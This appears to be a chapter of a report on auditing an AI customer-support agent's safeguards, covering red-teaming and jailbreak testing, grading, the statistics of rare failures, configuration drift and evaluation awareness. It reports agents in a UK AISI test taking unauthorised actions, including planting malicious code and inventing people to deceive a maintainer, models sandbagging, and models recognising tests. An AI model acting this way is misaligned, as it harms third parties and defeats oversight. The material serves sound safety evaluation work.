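A test of the model alone covers only one of the retailer's safeguards. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, come from testing the main model without the classifiers used in the product. They are useful for judging the model's own training, but they probably overstate how much harmful output an ordinary user could get. The retailer's testers need release 4.2 with its system prompt, filter, tools and account limits.

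Auditors can check whether the retailer's test copy matches its public website by sending the same hundred requests to both. The wording of the answers will differ by chance, but the filter should block roughly the same requests on each. If it blocks 31 requests on the test copy and 12 on the website, the retailer has supplied a stricter system than the one its customers use.

The testers should also use ordinary customer accounts. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce changed the identity they presented to AI models while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the researchers presented themselves as staff of an AI company. An account name that suggests an audit, such as "safety-audit-01", could therefore make the agent look better than it is.

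Some differences from the real product help the testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests giving them a clear statement of what the policy forbids and a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't spend time rediscovering those. The retailer would also have to exempt their accounts from automatic bans, which might otherwise end the test early. Real attackers risk a ban, so the report should mention the exemption.

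### Running the attacks and grading the answers

If the retailer sees the test cases in advance, it can block them without making the agent any safer. The testers therefore write their own cases and keep them on their own computers. The cases need to include plain requests and slang, English and Spanish, and both single questions and conversations of up to 50 messages. Each prompt the testers send ends up in the retailer's logs, so they hold back a third of the cases for a later re-test. OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra by taking half the prompts in each of its fixed sets from an attacking AI model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data.

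Suppose the testers carry out 2,000 attacks, using a program to send the messages. Claim A then allows at most nine failures. Reading 2,000 conversations is tedious, so another AI model grades them. If this grader wrongly marks 1 per cent of safe answers as harmful, it will flag about 20 failures even if the agent made no mistakes, so a person has to read every answer it flags.

The grader may also pass harmful answers. To check, two clinicians grade 300 of the conversations, chosen to include many borderline ones, without seeing the grader's marks or each other's. If the clinicians disagree with each other about 30 of the 300, the scoring guide is too loose to support a claim about a rate of 1 in 200, and the testers have to rewrite the guide and grade again.

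When the testers find a serious failure, they should tell the retailer that day, because a customer could find the same weakness. For each failure, they record the full conversation, the settings, the time and the number of earlier attempts. They also record the approaches that did not work and the hours spent on each. They put the working attacks in a restricted annex.

### Four ways to attack a safeguard

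| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Whether one version does better than another on identical cases | Attacks written after the set |
| Expert red teaming | What a skilled person can achieve in a known number of hours | Ideas that did not occur to these experts |
| Automated attack | Whether a very large number of variations turns up a weakness | Weaknesses outside the program's search |
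| Public bounty | What a large and varied group comes up with for a reward | Weaknesses that people keep to themselves or never look for |

Fixed sets of prompts allow a direct comparison between versions. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the choice of prompts can favour one version. In the system card, OpenAI explains that attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed sets to get past earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do worse. A set also can't show further improvement once models reach the top score. OpenAI retired one set of attacks hidden in data from connected apps after GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000 on it.

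Unlike a fixed set, experts can follow up a half-successful attack. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the result depends heavily on their skill and creativity, and that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after launch. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that red teaming usually stops as soon as harmful text appears. Testers rarely ask whether a person could use the text, or whether an ordinary web search would have been just as helpful. This gap matters a good deal for claims about weapons, but less for claim A, which the agent breaks by giving the method, whatever the customer then does with it.

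Researchers can test how useful an AI system is with a *human uplift trial*, which compares people who have the system with similar people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Some novices attempted biosecurity knowledge tasks with access to several leading models, and others with only internet search. Running such a trial for self-harm would be unethical.

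Testers' programs can now improve an attack by themselves, whereas earlier ones sent many variations of known tricks. Anthropic reported that the American and British government testing institutes, both of which it had worked with, built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective general one. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced a technique that automatically produces such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

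A bounty attracts people whom firms would not think of hiring. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends adding members of the public to expert teams because they widen the range of risks tested. Anthropic said it would open a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. But nobody knows how much testing people do in response to a bounty. If the retailer offers $500 for a self-harm failure and receives no reports in three months, the agent may be robust, or the people able to break it may have chosen better-paid work.

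### Why testers report effort

Claim A's limit of 1 in 200 attacks has a flaw that shows up only in testing, because the success rate depends on which attacks the testers include. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 1 in 100, and the claim fails. If the testers add 8,000 clumsy attacks that all fail, the rate becomes 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500, and the claim passes even though the agent is no safer.

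The rate can also mislead because attackers try again. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 200 chance of success, a person has about a 39 per cent chance of getting through in 100 attempts and about a 92 per cent chance in 500. Real attackers may do better because they learn from each failure. OpenAI's tests of Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation account for repeated attempts by passing the model only if it withstands all *n* attempts in a given budget.

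A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works across many harmful requests. It makes the average rate almost meaningless, because anyone who has one succeeds nearly every time while others may not succeed at all. Testers therefore often report how long it took them to find one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

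The institute's Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave further comparisons from its work.

| Comparison | Quicker to defeat | Slower to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Older: 10 minutes | Newer: over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Other harmful requests: about 10 minutes | Biological misuse: about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

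The middle row matters most to the retailer. Its supplier may truthfully advertise that experts needed hours to get biological information out of the model, but companies often add safeguards for only one kind of misuse, so this gives little assurance about self-harm. The retailer has to test its own claim. It also cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to break. In a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in its resistance to attack.

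Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. The time needed to discover an attack is also a poor guide to the time needed to reuse it. Once someone posts a method that took seven hours to find, the next person may need only minutes. Instead of giving a single figure, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* plots the effort an attacker needs against the number of harmful requests. With a universal jailbreak, the curve would rise steeply at first and then stay almost flat.

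Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but still less than one expert's working day. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

### Attack and repair before the launch of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, three groups attacked the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes what each group did and found.

OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks, and this fell to zero after OpenAI added further safeguards.

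Four private red-teaming organisations tested the system for more than a month, starting on 3 June, using both human experts and automated methods. They had a copy that behaved like the product, and could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that blocks answers and see the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI fixed everything they reported before launch.

UK AISI had similar access, plus the exact wording of the policy. It worked in rounds, reporting jailbreaks and then attacking the repaired system. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

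The first two groups' results do not establish that OpenAI closed the gaps, because the zero applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied. UK AISI's rounds are better evidence about future attacks, because its testers looked for new ones each time. The testers also had information that outsiders lack, so an ordinary attacker would need longer, though OpenAI does not estimate how much longer. An ordinary attacker would also have to avoid having their account restricted or suspended.

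### Testing again after a repair

Suppose the retailer's testers found 14 attacks that worked, 11 of them in Spanish, and the retailer added a filter in release 4.3. The testers first repeat those 14 attacks. If the filter blocks them all, the testers try cases they had withheld from the retailer and write new variations, in case the filter blocks only the original prompts. If the original attacks now fail but other Spanish ones succeed as often as before, the retailer has fixed very little.

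They also repeat attacks that the retailer blocked in earlier releases, because a new filter can let old attacks work again. *Reality Check* suggests regular rounds of red teaming for this reason, and OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. At least one tester should be new, since people who found the original weakness tend to look for similar ones.

A successful re-test supports a claim about release 4.3. The auditor's conclusion about July to September still includes the 14 failures in release 4.2, which customers were using then.

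### Counting wrongly refused requests

The testers also send harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, because an agent that refused every request would pass claim A. In these messages, a customer may ask to return a set of kitchen knives, ask whether a medicine cabinet locks, or complain that a late delivery is "killing" her. If the retailer had 4.5 million ordinary conversations in a month and the filter wrongly blocked 1 in 500, it would block 9,000 conversations. Staff under pressure from complaints might then switch the filter off.

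Wrong refusals can also be dangerous. Someone who tells the agent about suicidal thoughts without asking for a method should get a kind reply and a crisis line number. An auditor who counted only dangerous answers would not penalise an agent for ending the chat.

OpenAI's results for biology show why the two errors belong side by side. The table gives the model's own behaviour, without the outer filters.

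| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

Judged by the middle column alone, the models got slightly worse. But GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about three in ten of the harmless requests in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about one in ninety. Whether fewer wrongful refusals justify a small loss of safety depends on how much harm a severe answer could do and how well the outer filters catch it. A developer can also make safeguards stricter, even if this hinders some harmless users. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but concedes that they cause friction for harmless users. Fable 5 also has a wider safety margin than earlier models, so its classifiers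 can block harmless requests that are not clearly safe.

### Looking inside the model

With white-box access, testers can look for things that the model's answers don't reveal. UK AISI tried this on models that researchers had told to perform badly on purpose. It trained *deception probes*, small classifiers that detect signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that used only the model's outputs and written reasoning became less accurate on harder tasks. Both methods became less accurate when UK AISI moved to a larger model and a more complex task.

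For claim A, internal evidence could help explain a failure, because two different faults can produce the same bad answer. If the model's activity shows that it identified a slang request as being about self-harm and answered anyway, the supplier needs to fix the model's refusal training. If the model never identified the request as being about self-harm, the supplier needs to train it on the slang.

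A model's internal activity is hard to use as evidence because people have to interpret it. Researchers use tools that pick out patterns and label them, with terms such as "transparency" or "risk", and a plausible label can make irrelevant evidence look convincing. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) measured this effect. A small AI model acted as auditor and wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. For each passage, it received different kinds of evidence, including notes drawn from the text and readings from inside another small model that had processed the passage. In a control condition, the readings looked the same but came from a different passage, and the auditor was not told. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

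| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Claims tied to the passage | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from the text | 3.87 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 10.13 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 9.65 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong readings almost as often as the right ones. Of the 60 reports in the control condition, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The auditor had read the passage and often understood it, but supported its conclusions with unrelated readings. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. When the auditor had both the notes and the correct readings, reviewers found its reports slightly more useful than those based on notes alone (4.92 against 4.68), but misuse also rose, to 2.13. It also had about seven times as many items of evidence,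 so the gain in usefulness may have come from quantity.

Yoo tested one small AI auditor on policy documents. Human experts looking for dangerous behaviour might do better, and they can use the same check on themselves. Before an expert analyses the support agent's failures, a colleague could mix in internal readings from ordinary conversations about delivery times. If the expert finds signs of self-harm in those as well, the testers should leave the internal evidence out of their conclusion.

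### When a test causes harm

Testing an AI agent can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine cybersecurity evaluation on networks built to resemble real ones. It had intentionally given the agents internet access and switched off the AI companies' cyber safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. The other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, which heard about them from UK AISI on 3 August.

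eWeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged the episode and said failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. Testers therefore need technical barriers that hold even when the model misbehaves, and should assume that it will look for gaps. In another UK AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol was given an impossible task and ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

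These precautions make some tests less realistic. Testers cannot see how an agent would behave with internet access if it has none. They can build imitation websites and repositories, but this is expensive. To find out the worst a model can do, they also have to switch off the safeguards that would contain it. After the incident, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, as part of a larger review of Claude security tests involving real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with an earlier Mythos model. UK AISI announced security changes to its own evaluations on 1 October and said that more work remained.

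The retailer's test is less dangerous but still needs limits. To test claim B, the testers try to make the agent pay $501, and any payment should come from a dummy account. The test copy must not be able to email real customers or change their orders. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it run, and the retailer should know whom to call if a message gets out. The testers need protection too, because reading answers about self-harm for two weeks can be distressing. The firm can rotate the work, let people decline it and arrange support before they start.

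## What a clean test result does and does not show

Suppose the retailer wants to tell its insurer that the support agent is safe. Its testers hold 3,000 conversations about self-harm with the agent, which never gives out a method. This result puts an upper limit on how often the agent could be failing, but the limit is higher than most people expect and depends on assumptions that real tests seldom fully meet.

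### The rule of three

If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of such conversations, each test has a chance of 1 − *p* of coming out clean, and *n* independent tests have a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of all coming out clean. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

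Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1 per cent. If 20,000 customers a month raise self-harm with the agent, the clean result is compatible with up to 20 harmful answers a month. Testers would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

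The 95 per cent confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight public sets of test prompts. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100.

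| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Chance of passing 520 tests cleanly | Chance of passing 2,100 | Chance of passing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A system that fails once in 1,000 requests would therefore pass AdvBench cleanly more often than not. Kaur still sees value in such tests because they work well for common failures. If an auditor is deciding between failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean run of AdvBench shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the factor is only 1.3.

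### Applying the rule to claim A

Claim A's limit of 1 failure in 200 deliberate attacks is practical to test, since 598 attacks without a failure would support it. But a good agent can easily fail a test that allows no failures. An agent that fails in 1 in 400 attacks, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing.

Testers can instead run more attacks and allow a few failures. Nine failures in 2,000 attacks would meet the claim as worded, because that is fewer than 1 in 200. But an agent with a true failure rate of nearly 0.8 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of failing nine times or fewer. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 200, the testers could accept at most four failures. The retailer and the auditor should agree beforehand whether the observed failure rate or its upper 95 per cent confidence limit must be below 1 in 200.

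Testers would need about 300,000 clean, randomly chosen conversations to support the limit of 1 in 100,000 for ordinary conversations, and hardly any of those would mention self-harm. They can avoid most of this work if harmful answers come only from conversations that mention it. With 4.5 million ordinary conversations a month, claim A permits fewer than 45 failures. If all of them come from the 20,000 relevant conversations, the failure rate in that group must stay below 0.225 per cent, and about 1,330 clean tests on a random sample from it would be enough. This only works if the testers can find the relevant conversations. A search for plain words would miss slang, so the testers would never sample the conversations that the filter handles worst.

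The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch 90 per cent, the observed failure rate is 0.9*p* when the true rate is *p*, and 3,000 apparently clean tests put the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.11 per cent instead of 0.1. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. The catch rate is itself an estimate. If the auditor plants 20 harmful answers and the graders catch 18, the true catch rate could be as low as 72 per cent, which would give a limit of about 0.14 per cent.

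The auditor needs even more tests if several limits have to hold at once. The 5 per cent chance of error then has to cover all of them together, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) explains for a different use of AI. An auditor who wants separate limits for English and Spanish could allow each a 2.5 per cent chance of error. The limit for each language is then about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so each needs about 3,700 clean tests to reach 0.1 per cent.

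### When 3,000 tests are worth fewer

Testers seldom write 3,000 unrelated prompts. They are more likely to write 120 and have a program produce 25 versions of each. If the agent refuses one version, it will probably refuse most of the others, so those add little information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *m* is the number of versions in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 versions and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.34 per cent. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the grouping directly.

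Companies sometimes leave out the information an outsider would need to make such a correction. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts, or about 1.2 per cent, had produced at least one harmful answer. But users receive individual answers, and outsiders cannot calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

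Testing each prompt more than once matters because a language model generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from the small model Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict from 20 answers to the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5 per cent of the time, so a test with one answer per prompt would differ from the majority verdict on about one prompt in 13.

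The gap is much wider for rare answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without any jailbreak. When they took only the model's most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0 to 27.1 per cent. Models with stronger safeguards may do better, but a test that asks each question once can't show whether they do.

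Expert red teaming should be counted by attempt rather than by message. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in the light of the last answer, has run one trial. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the easiest way to misuse the arithmetic in the tester's favour. A single failed attempt can still be good evidence if the expert would probably have succeeded against a weak system. The auditor can check this by having the expert attack a system with a known weakness, called a *positive control*. Suppose the expert breaks unsafe systems 90 per cent of the time and acceptable ones 10 per cent of the time. An unsafe system would then survive the attempt one time in ten and an acceptable one nine times in ten, so one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the expert broke 85 per cent of acceptable systems too, a failed attempt would multiply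 those odds by only 1.5.

### Attackers choose their prompts and try again

The rule of three limits an average over the conversations that the testers sampled, and an attacker has no reason to behave like the average customer. At 0.1 per cent per independent attempt, the rate that 3,000 clean tests leave open, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

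It makes no difference whether one person tries 1,000 times or 1,000 people try once.

An attacker who chooses the prompts can make failures far more frequent than they were in testing. Suppose the agent fails only when a customer writes in a particular mixture of Spanish and slang, and 1 in 10,000 test prompts uses that mixture. The testers would probably see no failures, but an attacker who knew the mixture could succeed every time, as with a universal jailbreak. Kaur shows that, without a further assumption connecting the test prompts to the prompts people use, a clean test sets no upper limit on failures in real use.

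Kaur also compared AdvBench and another public test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages were ordinary ones, so the comparison does not show whether the test sets resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

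### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Nobody can run three million careful tests for one claim, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer tests. A prompt that a model refuses once may still have a small chance of working on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such chance in a set of prompts rises in a regular pattern as the set grows.

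Suppose the best of 100 attack prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so ten times as many prompts brought the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the logarithm reaches −5.2 for 10,000 prompts and −3.9 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then work about once in 50 tries, even if none of the first 1,000 had worked during the test. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set and extend it.

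In experiments on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to look, but a tenfold error could turn a comfortable pass on claim A into a clear failure. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to words.

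*Importance sampling* is another approach. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered copy, and then corrected for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = average of (harm × chance of this answer from the real model ÷ chance from the altered copy).

"Harm" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If 100 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and the real model would give each of those 100 answers 1/2,000 as often as the copy does, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

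The altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the real model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the copy seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the real model does give. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that existing methods can return an estimate of zero for the rarest failures, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence of safety. The method also needs white-box access, so the retailer's testers would need help from the model's developer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered copy. It samples more heavily from half-finished answers that seem likely to become harmful, but it uses the model's internal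 activity to identify them.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the chance of rare behaviour using only black-box access. They divided a rare event into a series of less rare steps, such as an answer passing one length and then a greater one, and multiplied the chances of the steps. Three steps with a chance of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate, and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they studied excessively long or repetitive answers, and generated the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary. They caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

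### Replaying real conversations

A more direct way to test claim A on ordinary conversations is to replay real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with an older OpenAI model, removed the last answer and had a new model write its own. They used the count of bad answers as a forecast, then repeated the count on real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

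OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), by Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84 per cent of the time. Over all 20 categories, though, the estimated rates were no more accurate on average than assuming that the old model's rates would continue.

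OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Claim A's limit of 1 in 100,000 conversations is uncomfortably close to that.

An outside auditor without the company's logs can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat's conversations are general chatbot use, so they would probably be a poorer guide to how people talk to a shop's chatbot.

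### An older limit from software engineering

Engineers met the same obstacle in aircraft software, where the usual target for the most critical functions was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, showed that nobody could establish such a rate by testing alone. By the rule of three, doing so would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again, if testers know nothing else about it. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed 3,000 tests has roughly an even chance of passing the next 3,000.

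Companies often try to get round this by combining safeguards. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, multiplying the two rates suggests one failure in a million. Butler and Finelli criticised the equivalent argument about separately written programs that check each other, because it assumes that the programs fail independently, which testers can't confirm at such low rates either. The retailer has the same problem if slang confuses both the model and the filter. If half of the model's harmful answers are in slang that the filter cannot read, the combined rate is about 1 in 2,000.

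Kaur puts the limit of what AI tests can show at a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, assuming a budget of 100,000 independent tests and a fairly modest standard of evidence. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that companies stop building larger test sets and say which other evidence they rely on. For claim B, that evidence would be the payment code and the bank ledger.

### Whether customers use the system that was tested

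Configuration drift can make a careful test irrelevant. An engineer might shorten the system prompt, the developer might update the rented model, or a manager might relax the filter after complaints about refunds. In some of Angell and colleagues' tests, harmless rewording of a question changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The system prompt is part of what the model reads, so a small edit to it could have similar effects.

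Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates of bad behaviour in OpenAI's own traffic. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it did between one model and the next. The model itself may not have been the cause, because OpenAI had changed system prompts and other settings in the meantime, and users' habits may have changed too. An auditor who recorded only the model's name would have missed these changes.

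A company may also run several variants at once. Suppose the retailer sends 5 per cent of chats to a cheaper model when the main one is busy, and the cheaper model fails in 2 per cent of conversations about self-harm. The overall failure rate is then 0.1 per cent even if the main model never fails. Testers working at quiet times would never reach the cheaper model. The auditor therefore asks for a list of every model, language, app and experimental version in use, with each one's share of traffic, and samples all of them.

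Parts that pass their own tests can also fail in combination. Suppose the refund tool has a limit of $500 per customer per day without approval, and a separate voucher tool has the same limit. Even if both limits work perfectly, a customer could get a $400 refund and a $400 voucher on the same day, which would make claim B false, because that claim covers the total. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a test of one component. To avoid this error here, the testers have to attack the complete agent and try combinations of tools, including any tools the retailer added after the original design.

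### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically withdraw the finding when any of those conditions is no longer met. For the support agent, the conditions might look like this.

| Change | What happens to the conclusion |
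|---|---|
| New model version, or a different fallback model | Claim A lapses until the testers repeat the attacks and a sample of ordinary conversations |
| Edited system prompt or filter setting | Claim A lapses until a shorter re-test |
| New tool that can give customers money or credit | Claim B lapses until the auditor has checked the combined limit |
| New language or customer group | Both claims stay in force for existing customers only |
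| Serious incident | The auditor reviews the affected claim at once |
| No recorded change for three months | The auditor repeats a sample of the tests anyway |

The last row allows for unrecorded changes and new methods of attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of areas that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

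Automatic monitoring has the same statistical limits as any other test. A program that sends the agent 300 varied prompts every night has a 95 per cent chance each night of detecting a failure rate of 1 per cent, so it should quickly reveal that someone has switched off the filter. It has only a 26 per cent chance each night of detecting a rise to 0.1 per cent.

Auditors can sometimes extend a conclusion to a later version without starting again. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it agreed that the low-risk finding for Claude Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1, because the later model fell within limits the report had set in advance. METR based this judgement on confidential details of how the two models differed. The retailer's supplier would have to give an auditor similar information before anyone could treat a small model update as harmless.

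### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of the deployed system may behave differently if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. The model might behave better because people are watching, or worse because its actions seem to have no real consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 records and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

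These scores are hard to measure well. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. The results also depended on which model wrote the real conversations, because every judge rated one model's writing as especially natural. Asking a model directly shows what it can recognise when prompted, but doesn't show what it recognises unprompted.

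Williams and colleagues used several measures on one model, GPT-5.2. For the first row, a separate copy of the model classified each record as coming from a test or not.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Replayed conversations | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy identified the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| The model reasoned about how people oversee it | 0.84–76.0% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.12% |
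| The model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.018% |

The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The retailer's testers might reveal that they are testing by opening every chat with a question about self-harm and never mentioning an order.

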